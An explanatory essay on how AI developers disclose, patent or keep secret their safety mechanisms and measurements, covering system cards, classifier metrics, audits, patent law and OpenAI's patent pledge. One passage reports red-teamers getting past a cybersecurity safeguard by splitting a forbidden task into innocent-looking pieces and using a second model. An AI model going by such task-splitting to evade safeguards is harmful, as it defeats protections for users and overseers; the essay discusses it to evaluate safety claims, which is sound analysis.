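# Publishing, patenting or keeping secret: AI safety mechanisms and the credibility of closed safety measurement

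## What can be open or closed in a claim that an AI system is safe?

When a company releases a new large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it usually publishes its claims about the model's safety in a system card. This document describes the tests the company ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house and wrote up the results itself. Readers can check some parts of such a document but have to take the company's word for others.

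Developers have reason to withhold information because a rival could copy a method, an attacker could study a safeguard for gaps, and test data may contain users' private conversations. Customers, insurers and regulators depend on safety claims, so they have reason to want more disclosure. A safety claim has several parts that a company can open or close separately, so the dispute is too often framed as a single choice between "open" and "closed" AI.

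### The mechanism and the measurement

A safety mechanism is a method or component meant to make an AI system behave safely, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier, a smaller AI system that scans for requests touching on dangerous biology. Requests it flags go to a less capable model. To train it, Anthropic's staff wrote rules that separate permitted from forbidden content and made training examples from them.

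A safety measurement is a test or analysis meant to show how safe or dangerous an AI system is. The obvious way to measure a filter is to count how often it lets a dangerous request through (a false negative) and how often it blocks a harmless one (a false positive). Neither count means much alone, since a filter that blocked everything would have no false negatives. Anthropic came fairly close to that in June 2026, when it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked while it worked on a more precise filter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model.

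In August Anthropic announced that, in its own testing, a retrained classifier had cut these biology-related switches by about 85%. This is plainly an improvement for a student with a question about proteins, but for everyone else it is one only if the new classifier doesn't let through more dangerous requests than the old one did. Anthropic gave no rate for this in the announcement. It said only that it had verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful research content and for research that could be used for good or bad ends.

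The classifier is the mechanism and the 85% is a measurement, and sharing them has different effects. Knowing how the classifier works lets a developer build another one. An outsider who has the test behind the 85% can check the number, perhaps without knowing how the classifier works.

In practice the two can be hard to separate. For one test of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter, Anthropic sampled user traffic from its own monitoring probes, small detectors of suspicious activity. If the probes miss some kind of request, the sample probably contains few requests of that kind, so the filter's failure to catch them barely lowers its score.

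### The parts of a safety claim

In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma propose a matrix in which an AI system's data, source code, documentation, operating logs, safety mechanisms and other components can each be open, partly open or closed. They object to placing whole systems on a single scale from open to closed. A safety claim can be divided in the same way into the description of the method, the code and weights, the test questions, the model tested, the raw results, and the reasoning from those results to a conclusion.

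The description tells outsiders how a mechanism works. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), for example, describes a two-stage filter in some detail. The first stage is a linear probe, a detector that uses little compute to read the model's internal signals, and the second combines a probe with a separate classifier. Outsiders who also have the code and the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that largely determine its behavior, can run the filter themselves. This helps researchers test the filter and attackers practice against it, which is why Nobel and colleagues call openness in safety systems a double-edged sword.

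The remaining parts belong to the measurement. Some researchers test on questions that anyone can download. *RealGuard* (2026), a paper on another safety filter, reports results on 796 examples from WildGuard Test, 89 from ToxicChat and 2,210 from WildJailbreak, all public collections. Another laboratory can therefore run a rival filter on the same material, but it can also train a filter on it, which is one reason to keep some tests secret. Anthropic describes its main test of harmful requests by the kinds of prompt it contains, which cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. A description like this lets a reader judge how broad the test is, but not how hard it is.

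The result also depends on which version of the model the developer tests. In the same test, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful prompts without a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) and to 99.53% with the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its own website. The system prompt therefore cut the failure rate from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of about eleven, with no change to the underlying model. Anthropic ran both versions without the additional safeguards it applies in production, such as real-time probes, so neither figure is the failure rate of the finished product.

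Raw results are the individual answers and the grade each one received. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier paper on Anthropic's filters, reports that the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on a random sample of 5,000 conversations from the company's website. If that means percentage points, it amounts to 19 conversations. An outsider might want to read them to judge whether the refusals were reasonable, but they belong to users who did not write them for publication. The method is therefore open, but the evidence that it adds few refusals, one of its main selling points, is closed for a good reason.

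The reasoning behind a safety claim is easy to overlook because it often looks like part of the result. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent roughly 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and judged that one involved work its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces. Six of these sessions produced no working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw), and four produced one only with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic concluded that the testers had not obtained a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Because the company explained its reasoning, readers can disagree with it. Someone who expects real attackers to combine models might well count the four as failures of the safeguards.

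An invented sentence from a system card shows how these parts can come apart:

> Our biology filter blocked 99.2% of 4,000 dangerous requests, and we therefore consider the risk of misuse to be low.

Suppose that the company behind it has released the following.

| Part of the claim | What the invented company released | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the method | A paper on how it trains the filter | Open |
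| Code and weights | Nothing | Closed |
| Test questions | Ten samples out of 4,000 | Partly open |
| Model tested | The model's name, without version or settings | Partly open |
| Raw results | The overall percentage | Closed, apart from the total |
| Reasoning | The word "therefore" | Closed |

Of the 4,000 requests, 32 got through. An attacker would succeed about once in 125 attempts if these misses are scattered at random, but may succeed every time if all 32 used the same trick and the attacker knows it. The percentage is the same in both cases, so a reader would need the raw results to distinguish them. A statistician could add a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, but it would account only for chance in drawing these requests from a larger pool, not for the possibility that the whole pool was too easy.

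Even in the random case, the word "low" needs justification. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. Whether that is low depends on what a single success would give the attacker and on whether the company suspends accounts after the first few blocked requests, and the invented sentence covers neither.

### Publication, patent and trade secret

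A developer that has invented a mechanism can treat it in three ways.

| | What the public learns | Who may use it | How long protection lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | As much as the author describes | Anyone, unless a patent or license restricts use | None |
| Patent | How the invention works | The owner and those it licenses | Usually 20 years from filing |
| Trade secret | Nothing, unless it leaks or somebody works it out | The holder, its confidential partners, and anyone who finds the same thing by honest means | No fixed limit while it stays secret |

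A patent is a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. A government grants it in return for publication of how the invention works. A trade secret needs no registration. According to the trade secrets guide from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, most countries apply three conditions: people in the relevant business do not generally know the information, it has commercial value because it is secret, and the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, typically including confidentiality agreements. WIPO lists the term of a patent as generally 20 years and that of a trade secret as "unlimited".

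Patents and trade secrets differ most in how they treat a person who has the same idea independently. A patent binds her even if she has never heard of its owner, but a trade secret leaves her free to use or publish her discovery, and publication ends the secret for everybody. She may generally also take apart a product she has bought to learn how it works, although in some countries a contract can forbid this. A filter that runs only on its developer's servers is harder to take apart than a product people can buy, so secrecy is more practical for it than for most hardware.

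Companies also combine publishing, patenting and secrecy. *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020) found that large AI developers patented heavily while giving away much of the same work, partly to deter lawsuits and partly to attract researchers. WIPO points out that a firm can also patent an invention and keep closely related know-how secret.

Trade secret law can also protect measurements. WIPO says a business may protect knowledge of its failures, such as unsuccessful attempts to control a medicine's side effects, because a competitor who learned of them could avoid repeating them. By that logic, trade secret law might cover a list of attacks that got past a filter, which is the part of a safety test outsiders would most like to see.

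### Reproducing a result, auditing it and trusting its author

A reader who doubts the hypothetical 99.2% figure might try to reproduce it, look for an audit, or decide whether to trust the company. People sometimes use "verified" for all three, but each gives a different reason to believe the figure.

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as getting consistent results on the same question from newly collected data, and generalizability as the extent to which results hold in other contexts or populations.

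An outsider would need the 4,000 requests, the filter and the grading rules to reproduce the 99.2%. Doing so would expose a calculation error or a made-up number, but not a bad test, because easy requests would give everyone the same high score. To replicate the result, she would write her own dangerous requests and send them to the product. That requires fewer of the company's secrets, but a lower score could mean either that the filter is worse than the company believes or that her requests are harder.

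Replication from outside also requires that outsiders can tell when the mechanism has acted. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed in the Fable 5 system card that it would degrade answers to prompts that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models, without showing users when it did so. Understanding AI reported that critics worried academics could no longer test the model properly, because a poor answer might reflect either the model's ability or the hidden safeguard. Anthropic gave way the day after the release and switched to a visible handover to a weaker model. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 notes that a previous version had described the safeguard's initial form.

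*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the auditing of leading AI companies as rigorous verification of their safety and security claims by third parties with deep, secure access to non-public information. An auditor can investigate things that rerunning a test would not reveal, such as whether a company softened or withheld unfavorable findings. But the public does not see what the auditor saw, so it has to rely on the auditor's competence and independence.

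An audit does not always remove the need to trust the company either. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on information the company supplies, and the auditor can rule out significant deception only at the highest level. In January 2026 they placed the best current practice at the lowest level and considered the top two not yet feasible.

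Readers have to rely on trust in the author for the parts of a claim that nobody outside the company has checked. They can base that trust on the company's record, what it would lose if caught in a falsehood, and whether it reports results that embarrass it. Anthropic, for instance, reported that Fable 5.1 handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than its recent predecessors when it ran without a system prompt. But a candid company can still be mistaken, and its sincerity is not evidence that it asked the right questions.

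The remaining questions are how developers should share their safety mechanisms and how much a closed measurement counts as evidence when outsiders cannot examine its tests, data, model or analysis well enough to check the result. A single product can be open in one respect and closed in the other. A company could keep its filter secret and still let independent testers measure how often it fails, or publish the filter in full and support it with figures from conversations that nobody else may read. The case for publishing a filter depends on whether other developers would use the details to protect their users or attackers would use them to find gaps. A reported failure rate is stronger evidence if the company would have been unlikely to publish the same figure for a worse filter.

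## What does a patent on a safety mechanism reveal, and whom does it stop?

In a patent's description, the inventors explain what they made and how to make it. The claims, a list of numbered sentences at the end, define what the owner can stop others from doing. Another developer or an attacker can learn from the whole description, but the owner can sue only over what falls within the claims. The claims are almost always much narrower than the description, as the patent firm PatentVest points out in *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026).

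### From filing to expiry

Suppose a company files a US patent application for a new safety filter on March 1, 2023. A rival who independently files for the same filter a week later is too late. Anything first made public after March 1 does not count as prior art, the earlier public knowledge that can prevent a patent. The company also has 12 months to file in other countries while keeping its March 1 date.

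The US patent office keeps the application confidential for about 18 months. During that time the company can withdraw it and keep the filter a trade secret. If the company declares that it will not seek patents abroad, it can also ask the office not to publish the application unless the patent is granted. The delay hides recent filings from anyone surveying what developers have built. PatentVest noted that in July 2026 the public could not yet see what OpenAI had filed since roughly early 2025.

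The office publishes the application in September 2024. Publication often comes before the office has made any decision. An examiner checks whether the filter is something a patent can cover, whether it is new and not obvious, and whether the company has described and claimed it properly. AI inventions often have trouble with the first requirement. Wright, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, cites *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* as a sign that applying machine learning to a familiar process is no longer enough. The claimed invention has to improve how the AI itself works. A filter that used standard training to spot a new kind of dangerous request might well fail this test, while a better way of training filters would have a stronger case.

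Examiners do this work by reading. Prosecution Insights' *System and Method for Semi-Supervised Taxonomy Tagging of Documents* reproduces an examiner's letter about a Microsoft application for sorting text into categories. The examiner objected to claims that required "maximizing" the loss function, a measure of a model's errors that training normally reduces. The examiner also rejected several claims as an obvious combination of three earlier documents. The examiner read carefully and caught a slip that would have ruined the method for anyone who followed it literally, but did so from knowledge of how training works, without training a model.

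A patent can take three to five years to be granted, according to *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents*, an August 2024 post on the intellectual property blog IPKat. OpenAI obtained some of its patents in nine or ten months by requesting accelerated grants. But another OpenAI application, filed in May 2024, was in its fifth round of examination two years later, according to Prosecution Insights' *Interactions Between Assistant-Type Agents*.

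The company cannot sue anyone for infringement until the patent office grants the patent. Even then, a product infringes a claim only if it has every feature the claim lists. IPKat quotes a claim from an OpenAI patent on text editing. The claim's steps include generating text under a user's instructions, replacing part of the text when the user gives new instructions, and training the model further on the output. A competitor's editor that does everything except the further training falls outside the claim's wording. Long claims are therefore often easy to design around, but shortening a claim makes it more likely to cover something that already existed.

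The filter's patent would expire on March 1, 2043, if the company kept paying the renewal fees, and anyone could then use the invention. AI changes quickly, so a filter designed for the models of 2023 will probably have little practical use by then.

### What the description must contain

Bonadio, Alonso and Tayal trace the duty to disclose to Article 29 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. The article requires patent applicants to describe an invention clearly and completely enough for an expert in the field to reproduce it. US law also requires the description to show that the inventors possessed the invention when they filed, and to include the best way they knew of carrying it out. In 2011 Congress stopped courts from invalidating patents for breaching this last duty, so a company that withholds its best settings runs little risk of losing its patent.

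Applicants can usually meet these duties without handing over code, weights or training data, because the expert has to be able to reproduce the claimed invention, not the company's product. If a claim covers a filter trained by a certain sequence of steps, an engineer who follows those steps with her own data has made the claimed invention, even though her weights will differ and her filter may be worse. US courts generally assume that a competent programmer can write the code once she knows what it has to do, as the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, explained in *Fonar v. General Electric* (1997). IPKat observes that OpenAI's patents describe the architecture and training of its models only broadly and add examples of how the models are used.

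Training data is more contentious. In 2020 a board of appeal at the European Patent Office turned down an application for a neural network that estimated how much blood the heart pumps, because the description gave no usable account of the data needed to train it. The office's guidelines now require applicants to disclose any characteristics of the data that the result depends on, unless an expert could work them out unaided, but generally not the data set itself. A commenter under the IPKat post went further, arguing that applicants have to disclose their training data, and doubted that many would be willing to.

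Bonadio and colleagues think the required description is often impossible because nobody can fully explain the logic inside many trained networks. That seems too pessimistic for a safety filter. Inventors have to teach others how to make and use an invention, not why it works, and they can describe a training procedure even if nobody understands the resulting network. One remedy that Bonadio and colleagues discuss would still be useful. Applicants would deposit data, weights or a runnable copy with the patent office in confidence, much as inventors already deposit biological material, so that examiners or accredited auditors could reproduce the result. Neither the US nor the European office requires this today.

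### OpenAI's moderation classifier

OpenAI offers developers a free service, the Moderation endpoint, that checks text for sexual, hateful or violent content and for the promotion of self-harm. According to OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling*, the company released a technical paper and an evaluation data set along with the classifier behind the endpoint. The paper, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), explains in detail how the team built the classifier.

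Its main difficulty was that the worst content is rare. In one experiment, only 0.09% of randomly sampled texts concerned self-harm, or about two in 2,000. The team therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose which texts people label next. Some texts are still picked at random, some because the classifier scores them as probably undesired, and some because its predictions about them are least certain. This raised the share of self-harm texts to 1.85%, or about 37 in 2,000. The team then retrained the classifier on the enlarged data and repeated the process, for three rounds in all.

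Markov and colleagues also looked for wrong labels. They split the training data in two, trained a model on each half, and used each model to predict the labels of the other half. Where the predictions differed from the existing labels, auditors checked a random sample. If more than 30% of the labels in the sample were wrong, people relabeled every text where the prediction and label differed. The team also removed words from a text one by one until the classifier's score dropped, which showed which words the score depended on. An early version had rated the phrase "black women" on its own as hateful with high confidence.

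OpenAI also applied for a patent (publication number US2024362421A1). According to PatentVest's summary, the application covers training a moderation model in rounds, correcting the data and adjusting the model each time, until the results settle. PatentVest also mentions a safeguard against models that fixate on a single loaded word. Most of this also appears in the paper. Training until the results settle may be an addition, since the paper's experiment simply ran for three rounds.

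The application's number also shows that the US office published it in 2024. Publication normally follows the first filing by about 18 months, so OpenAI probably filed between mid-2022 and mid-2023. Gillham explains in *OpenAI Patent List* that the suffix A1 marks a published application and B1 or B2 marks a granted patent. PatentVest's list of July 2026 still gives the A1 number, while four of the six entries in the same group have B numbers, so the office had probably not granted the patent by then. Applicants can amend their claims during examination, so nobody can know exactly what a patent will cover until it is granted.

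Markov and colleagues published details about their classifier that no patent office would have required. Their paper compares it with Perspective API, a competing tool. The classifier was better at detecting hateful content in two outside collections that the team had not trained on, but worse in four of the five categories of a third, the Jigsaw collection. The paper also reports that only about 5% of the training samples were not in English. The team released a test set built from public data, but kept back the one containing users' texts for privacy and legal reasons.

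Even so, an outsider who follows the paper step by step will not reproduce OpenAI's classifier. The team scored its models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a classifier catches undesired texts without flagging harmless ones, up to a maximum of 1. Self-harm detection on OpenAI's own traffic changed as follows:

| Training data | Score for self-harm |
|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.063 |
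| The same plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.086 |
| The same plus 60,000 labeled examples from OpenAI's traffic | 0.621 |

Most of the improvement came with data that only OpenAI had. A further training technique raised the first two scores to 0.281 and 0.296, but it also used the company's unlabeled traffic. A large rival could repeat the procedure on its own users' texts. A university group with no users would know the full procedure but, judging by these figures, would end up with a poor detector of self-harm.

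The application is also out of date. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced a successor, built on GPT-4o, that handles images as well as text. Applicants cannot add new material to a description after filing, so an application from 2022 or 2023 cannot describe how OpenAI built a classifier on a model it released in 2024.

### Publishing first and filing later

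OpenAI published its paper in August 2022. If it filed the patent application after that, the United States and Europe would treat the earlier publication very differently.

Under US law, a disclosure by the inventors themselves does not count as prior art if they file a patent application within one year of it, so OpenAI had until August 2023 to file. The likely filing dates, from mid-2022 to mid-2023, all fall either before the paper or within that year. But the paper has eight authors, and if an application names fewer inventors, the examiner can ask for a statement that the remaining authors did not contribute to the invention.

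Europe has no such general grace period. Under the European Patent Convention, anything available to the public anywhere before the filing date counts against an application, including the applicant's own paper. The Convention's narrow exceptions, for disclosures that abuse the applicant's rights and for displays at certain official exhibitions, do not cover a company that posts its own paper online. If OpenAI filed after August 2022, it could obtain a valid European patent only on features that the paper neither contains nor makes obvious. The European Patent Office also grants patents only for technical inventions, and it does not regard sorting texts by their content as a technical purpose in itself.

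If the US office grants the patent, a developer in Boston would therefore need a license to use a method from the paper that a developer in Munich may be free to use. PatentVest writes that publishing an idea permanently bars everyone, including the author, from patenting it. This is broadly true in Europe from the day of publication, but in the United States the author has a year to file.

The European rule need not delay publication much. A company that wants patents in both places can file first and publish the next day. PatentVest found that OpenAI applied for patents on its writing tool Canvas three days before the launch and on its video generator Sora the day before the announcement. Scientists without a patent lawyer benefit more from the American rule, since they can publish a safety method and decide later whether to patent it.

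### May a researcher build and test a patented mechanism?

Anyone can read a patent, criticize it and publish ideas for defeating the mechanism without infringing the patent. Sending test requests to the owner's service with permission doesn't infringe it either, although the terms of service may limit what a researcher can do there. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the successor classifier is free to use up to a rate limit, so a researcher can measure many of its errors without building anything.

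She can infringe the patent by rebuilding the mechanism herself, even if the copy never leaves the laboratory, because a US patent covers making and using an invention as well as selling it. She might have good reasons to rebuild it, such as looking inside it, changing one component at a time, or attacking it without the owner watching. Some weaknesses are hard to find any other way.

American judges have recognized an exception to patent infringement for experiments since 1813. In *Whittemore v. Cutter*, Justice Joseph Story wrote that Congress could not have meant to punish someone who built a machine merely for philosophical experiments, or to find out whether it produced its described effects. The second purpose is almost exactly that of a safety researcher testing whether a patented mechanism works. But later courts read the exception so narrowly that little of it remains.

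The leading modern case is *Madey v. Duke University* (2002). John Madey, a physicist, ran a laser laboratory at Duke and owned patents on some of its equipment. He left after a dispute, and sued when the university kept using the equipment. A lower court accepted that much of Duke's use was experimental, but the Federal Circuit disagreed. It limited the experimental-use exception to acts done solely "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". The court reasoned that research projects further a university's legitimate business by educating students and helping to attract grants and faculty, even if the university isn't seeking a profit. By this standard a hobbyist may be exempt, but a professor, a nonprofit evaluator and a government-funded laboratory probably are not. Congress has created a separate exemption for tests that generate data for drug regulators,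 but not for tests of AI safety.

Most European countries exempt experiments that relate to the subject matter of the invention. The agreement behind the Unified Patent Court, which hears patent cases for many EU members, contains such an exemption, and so do British and German law. The exemption depends on whether the researcher is studying the invention or using it as a tool to study something else. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a commercial motive does not rule out the exemption, as long as the experiment seeks knowledge about the invention.

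The following table assumes that a valid patent covering a filter is in force where the work takes place.

| What the researcher does | United States | Most of Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a criticism of the patent | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tests the owner's service with permission | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rebuilds the filter to learn how it fails | Probably infringes if this is part of her job | Usually exempt |
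| Uses the rebuilt filter to clean data for another study | Probably infringes | Usually infringes, though Belgian law exempts it |
| Protects the users of a product with it | Infringes | Infringes |

The European exemption protects some kinds of audit better than others. In *Monsanto v. Stauffer* (1985), the English Court of Appeal accepted trials meant to discover something unknown or test a hypothesis, but not trials meant to show a customer or regulator that a product works as its maker says. Under this ruling, an auditor who rebuilt a competitor's filter to find out how it fails would have a good argument for the exemption. The argument would be weaker for an auditor who ran standard tests to complete a regulator's form, although the public may need that work just as much.

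Whatever the legal risk, a patent owner has little to gain from suing a laboratory. US courts normally award at least a reasonable royalty, which would be small for a filter that earns nothing. The defendant might also persuade the court to invalidate the patent, and a company that sued people for testing its safety would invite suspicion. Lumenci's *OpenAI Patent Portfolio Analysis* counted no litigated OpenAI patents as of September 2025. In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI pledges to use its patents only defensively, but the pledge excludes anyone whose activities "harm us or our users", and a company could try to argue that this phrase covers publishing an attack.

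Even an unlikely patent suit is a serious risk, because defending one in the United States can cost millions of dollars. A lawyer's letter may therefore be enough to end a small group's project. Madey's suit also grew out of a personal falling-out, which a forecast based on commercial incentives would have missed. The immediate risk from OpenAI's patent application on the moderation classifier is small, because OpenAI cannot sue anyone over the application while it is pending.

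### What patents disclose that secrecy would hide

ChatGPT once told IPKat that OpenAI held no patents and that this fitted the company's aim of transparency. IPKat disagreed with both claims. On transparency, it replied that patent offices publish patents, whereas trade secrets are by definition undisclosed.

This is a good argument. To patent a filter it would otherwise hide, a developer has to put a dated description on the public record. Researchers everywhere can read the description, and developers in countries where the company has no patent can use the filter immediately. The company can also speak more freely once it has filed. A leak would end a trade secret, so every conversation with an outsider carries a risk, but a company that has filed for a patent can explain the invention to an auditor or at a conference without giving up its claim. This removes one of the main reasons a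 company that worries mainly about being copied would stay silent.

How much the public gains from a patent depends on what the company would have done without it. For the moderation classifier the gain was small, because the paper had described the method more than a year before the application became public. PatentVest's reading of the wider portfolio concludes that OpenAI patents what competitors can observe and keeps the rest secret. Outsiders can see much of how a writing tool works by using it, but a filter on a company's servers is mostly hidden from them. If PatentVest is right, OpenAI is least likely to patent the mechanisms that outsiders would learn the most about from a patent.

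A patent also does not establish that a mechanism works well. US applicants may describe experiments they have never run, provided they do not present them as completed. Under the European guidelines, applicants must do more than allege a technical effect, but they need not prove it comprehensively. PatentVest found that OpenAI repeatedly asserts gains such as "fewer inferences" in its patent descriptions without supporting data. It considers only the patent on Whisper, a speech recognition system, to be thoroughly supported by evidence.

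An examiner could grant the same patent on a filter that misses 1% of dangerous requests and on one that misses 20%, since both might be new, not obvious and of some use. The patent would not show whether the company had ever switched the filter on, or which version it was running. A customer who reads that a product has a "patented safety filter" learns something about the filter's novelty, but still needs a measurement of how often it fails.

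## Have patents kept safety methods from spreading?

There is little evidence so far that patents have kept AI safety methods from spreading. The leading AI developers own few patents on safety mechanisms, and there is no known lawsuit over one. But the record is short, since OpenAI filed its first patent application only in 2022. In other industries, outcomes for patented safety devices have varied widely.

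### What AI developers have patented

In July 2026 PatentVest counted 69 patent families at OpenAI, each a group of filings that protect the same invention in different countries or forms. OpenAI filed 49 itself. The other 20 came with two companies it bought in 2024, the chip startup Rain (16) and the database startup Rockset (4). PatentVest found that none of the 69 covers a model's architecture, its initial training or an alignment method (a way of training a model to behave as its developers intend).

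The count is rough because PatentVest lists US and international versions of the same invention as separate families, including three filings on one tool that lets a model operate a computer. It says that the 69 families describe 34 to 36 distinct inventions and that duplicates inflate the total by about a third. Those figures are inconsistent, since 35 is about half of 69. But 35 is roughly 30% less than 49, the number of OpenAI's own filings, so the estimate probably covers only those. PatentVest also worked mainly from the descriptions and says it has not yet read the claims closely.

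The headline depends even more on what counts as safety. OpenAI's 49 filings include the moderation classifier and a granted patent on a tool that removes personal information from text. For that tool, a large model learns to tell a public name in a news story from a private name in a medical record, and a smaller, cheaper model learns from its judgments and does the removal. Five more filings contain a safety mechanism as one part of a product. Three of these, on operating a computer, describe a layer that reads the model's description of its next action and blocks dangerous actions. Another describes an automatic check of each new custom assistant against OpenAI's policies, and the last describes a check that stops an impostor's website from posing as a trusted service. Counting these five and the two whose main purpose is safety, seven of the 49 filings (14%) include a safety mechanism,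 though OpenAI may have no patents on alignment training.

Anthropic has patented very little itself. PatentVest found that the company held about 17 patent families but had originally filed only one, which covers a model that operates software. Anthropic bought nearly all the others, and IBM appears in the ownership records of the oldest. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis*, which runs to September 2025, counted 61 patents in 18 families. Anthropic had acquired 60 of those patents, and Lumenci found no litigation or challenges involving any of the 61. The two counts are close, but PatentVest used Lumenci's to confirm its own.

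Neither count includes a patent on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, but it is too early to conclude that none exists. Anthropic published its first paper on them in January 2025. A US patent application filed just before then would have become public around July 2026, when PatentVest was counting. One filed in January 2026, using the American grace period, would stay confidential until about the middle of 2027.

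A company can hold a patent on a popular method without enforcing it. Google obtained a US patent in 2019 on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and there is no known case of it suing a competitor over the patent. Google has also released the code for at least one safety mechanism, SynthID-Text, a hidden statistical mark that identifies AI-written text. Its researchers described the method in *Nature* in October 2024.

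AI security firms have more reason to enforce patents, because safeguards are their product. In 2024, the security firm HiddenLayer obtained a US patent on using a model's intermediate results to detect prompt injection, text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions. This sounds similar to the probes in Anthropic's filters. Whether HiddenLayer could enforce the patent against such probes depends on its exact claims and on prior art, because researchers have trained probes on the internal signals of neural networks since at least 2016.

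In conventional computer security, Finjan's patents made protection more expensive but did not keep it off the market. Finjan held early patents on detecting malicious downloads by their behavior, and it sued several rivals. In 2015 a jury ordered one of them, Blue Coat, to pay about $39.5 million, though an appeals court later threw out part of the award. The rivals went on selling malware scanners.

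### The method nobody owns

The most widely used alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. People pick the better output from each pair a model produces. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used the method to turn its language models into ChatGPT, and by 2023 Anthropic and Meta had published detailed accounts of their own versions.

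According to PatentVest, OpenAI published RLHF without patenting it, which made the method prior art against everyone, including OpenAI. A patent office should therefore have refused any application filed in 2020 for the basic steps. But publication doesn't block patents with earlier filing dates, and companies can still patent improvements. One of OpenAI's pending applications covers the use of quick reactions, such as a heart or a thumbs-up, as cheap training feedback. If the office granted it in broad terms, a competitor could still train on comparisons, as the 2017 version of RLHF did, but might need a license to train on quick reactions. The office seems unlikely to grant such broad terms, because websites have long collected thumbs-up ratings.

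RLHF spread quickly among companies that could pay people to compare model responses, while those without the money depended on comparisons that others released. Anthropic published roughly 170,000 comparisons in 2022, and many academic groups trained on them. OpenAI kept private most of the comparisons it used to train its early ChatGPT models.

### OpenAI's patent pledge

A patent pledge is a patent owner's public promise not to enforce its patents, or to enforce them only under stated conditions. OpenAI made one on October 11, 2024, when it had few patents. Law360's *OpenAI Says It Will Only Use Its Patents 'Defensively'* (2024) cites a May 2024 count of four issued patents. By July 2026, PatentVest's list showed grant numbers for 26 of OpenAI's own 49 filings, so the pledge matters more now than when OpenAI made it.

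The operative part is a single sentence. OpenAI defines none of its terms, and each can be read narrowly or broadly:

| Words of the pledge | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| "only use our patents defensively" | OpenAI sues only those who have sued it over patents | OpenAI sues whenever it thinks its business needs protection |
| "threaten or assert a claim" | A patent claim | Any legal claim, such as a newspaper's copyright suit |
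| "initiate a proceeding" | A patent suit | Any proceeding, such as a request to cancel one of OpenAI's patents |
| "help someone else in such activities against us" | Paying for another company's patent suit | Giving evidence as an expert witness |
| "harm us or our users" | Breaking into OpenAI's systems or defrauding its customers | Anything that costs OpenAI money or reputation |

The last four rows are conditions on OpenAI's promise to use its patents only defensively. The promise holds "so long as" the other party does none of these things. If a party does any of them, OpenAI could use any of its patents against that party, defensively or not.

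Within days, Dennis Crouch, a law professor who runs the patent blog Patently-O, argued that the pledge didn't define "defensively" or "harm", so OpenAI could assert its patents aggressively and still say it was keeping its word. He contrasted OpenAI's pledge with IBM's irrevocable 2005 pledge not to assert 500 specific patents against open source software. Law360 asked OpenAI what it would count as defensive use or harm and received no immediate answer.

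Tesla's patent pledge gives some idea of how broadly a company can interpret "defensive". In 2014 Tesla promised not to sue anyone who used its technology in good faith, and later explained that this excluded companies that asserted intellectual property against Tesla, challenged its patents or sold knockoffs. In 2019 CAP-XX, an Australian energy storage company, sued a Tesla subsidiary over patents on supercapacitors. In 2023 Tesla sued CAP-XX in another court over two patents that were not on its list of pledged patents. The companies settled both cases in 2024. By Law360's account, Tesla broke no promise, but a small company that knew of the pledge only from the 2014 headlines might not have expected the suit.

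The pledge's exception for harm might leave a critical safety tester unprotected. Someone who only sends requests to ChatGPT and publishes the bad answers isn't infringing a patent, so she doesn't need the pledge. But suppose a researcher in the United States rebuilds OpenAI's patented tool for removing personal information and publishes examples of the kinds of names it misses. Rebuilding the tool probably infringes the patent. If she has threatened no legal action, the pledge should protect her unless she has harmed OpenAI or its users. OpenAI could say that she drove away customers and showed data thieves what gets through, both of which are harm if the word is taken literally.

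She could reasonably reply that the phrase ends a list of hostile legal acts, and that courts often interpret a general phrase in line with the specific ones before it. OpenAI also introduces the pledge with a commitment to collaboration and safety, and finding a leak in a privacy tool helps its users, especially if she reports it privately first and allows time for a fix. She would probably win that argument, but she would have to hire a lawyer. OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that exempts good-faith safety research.

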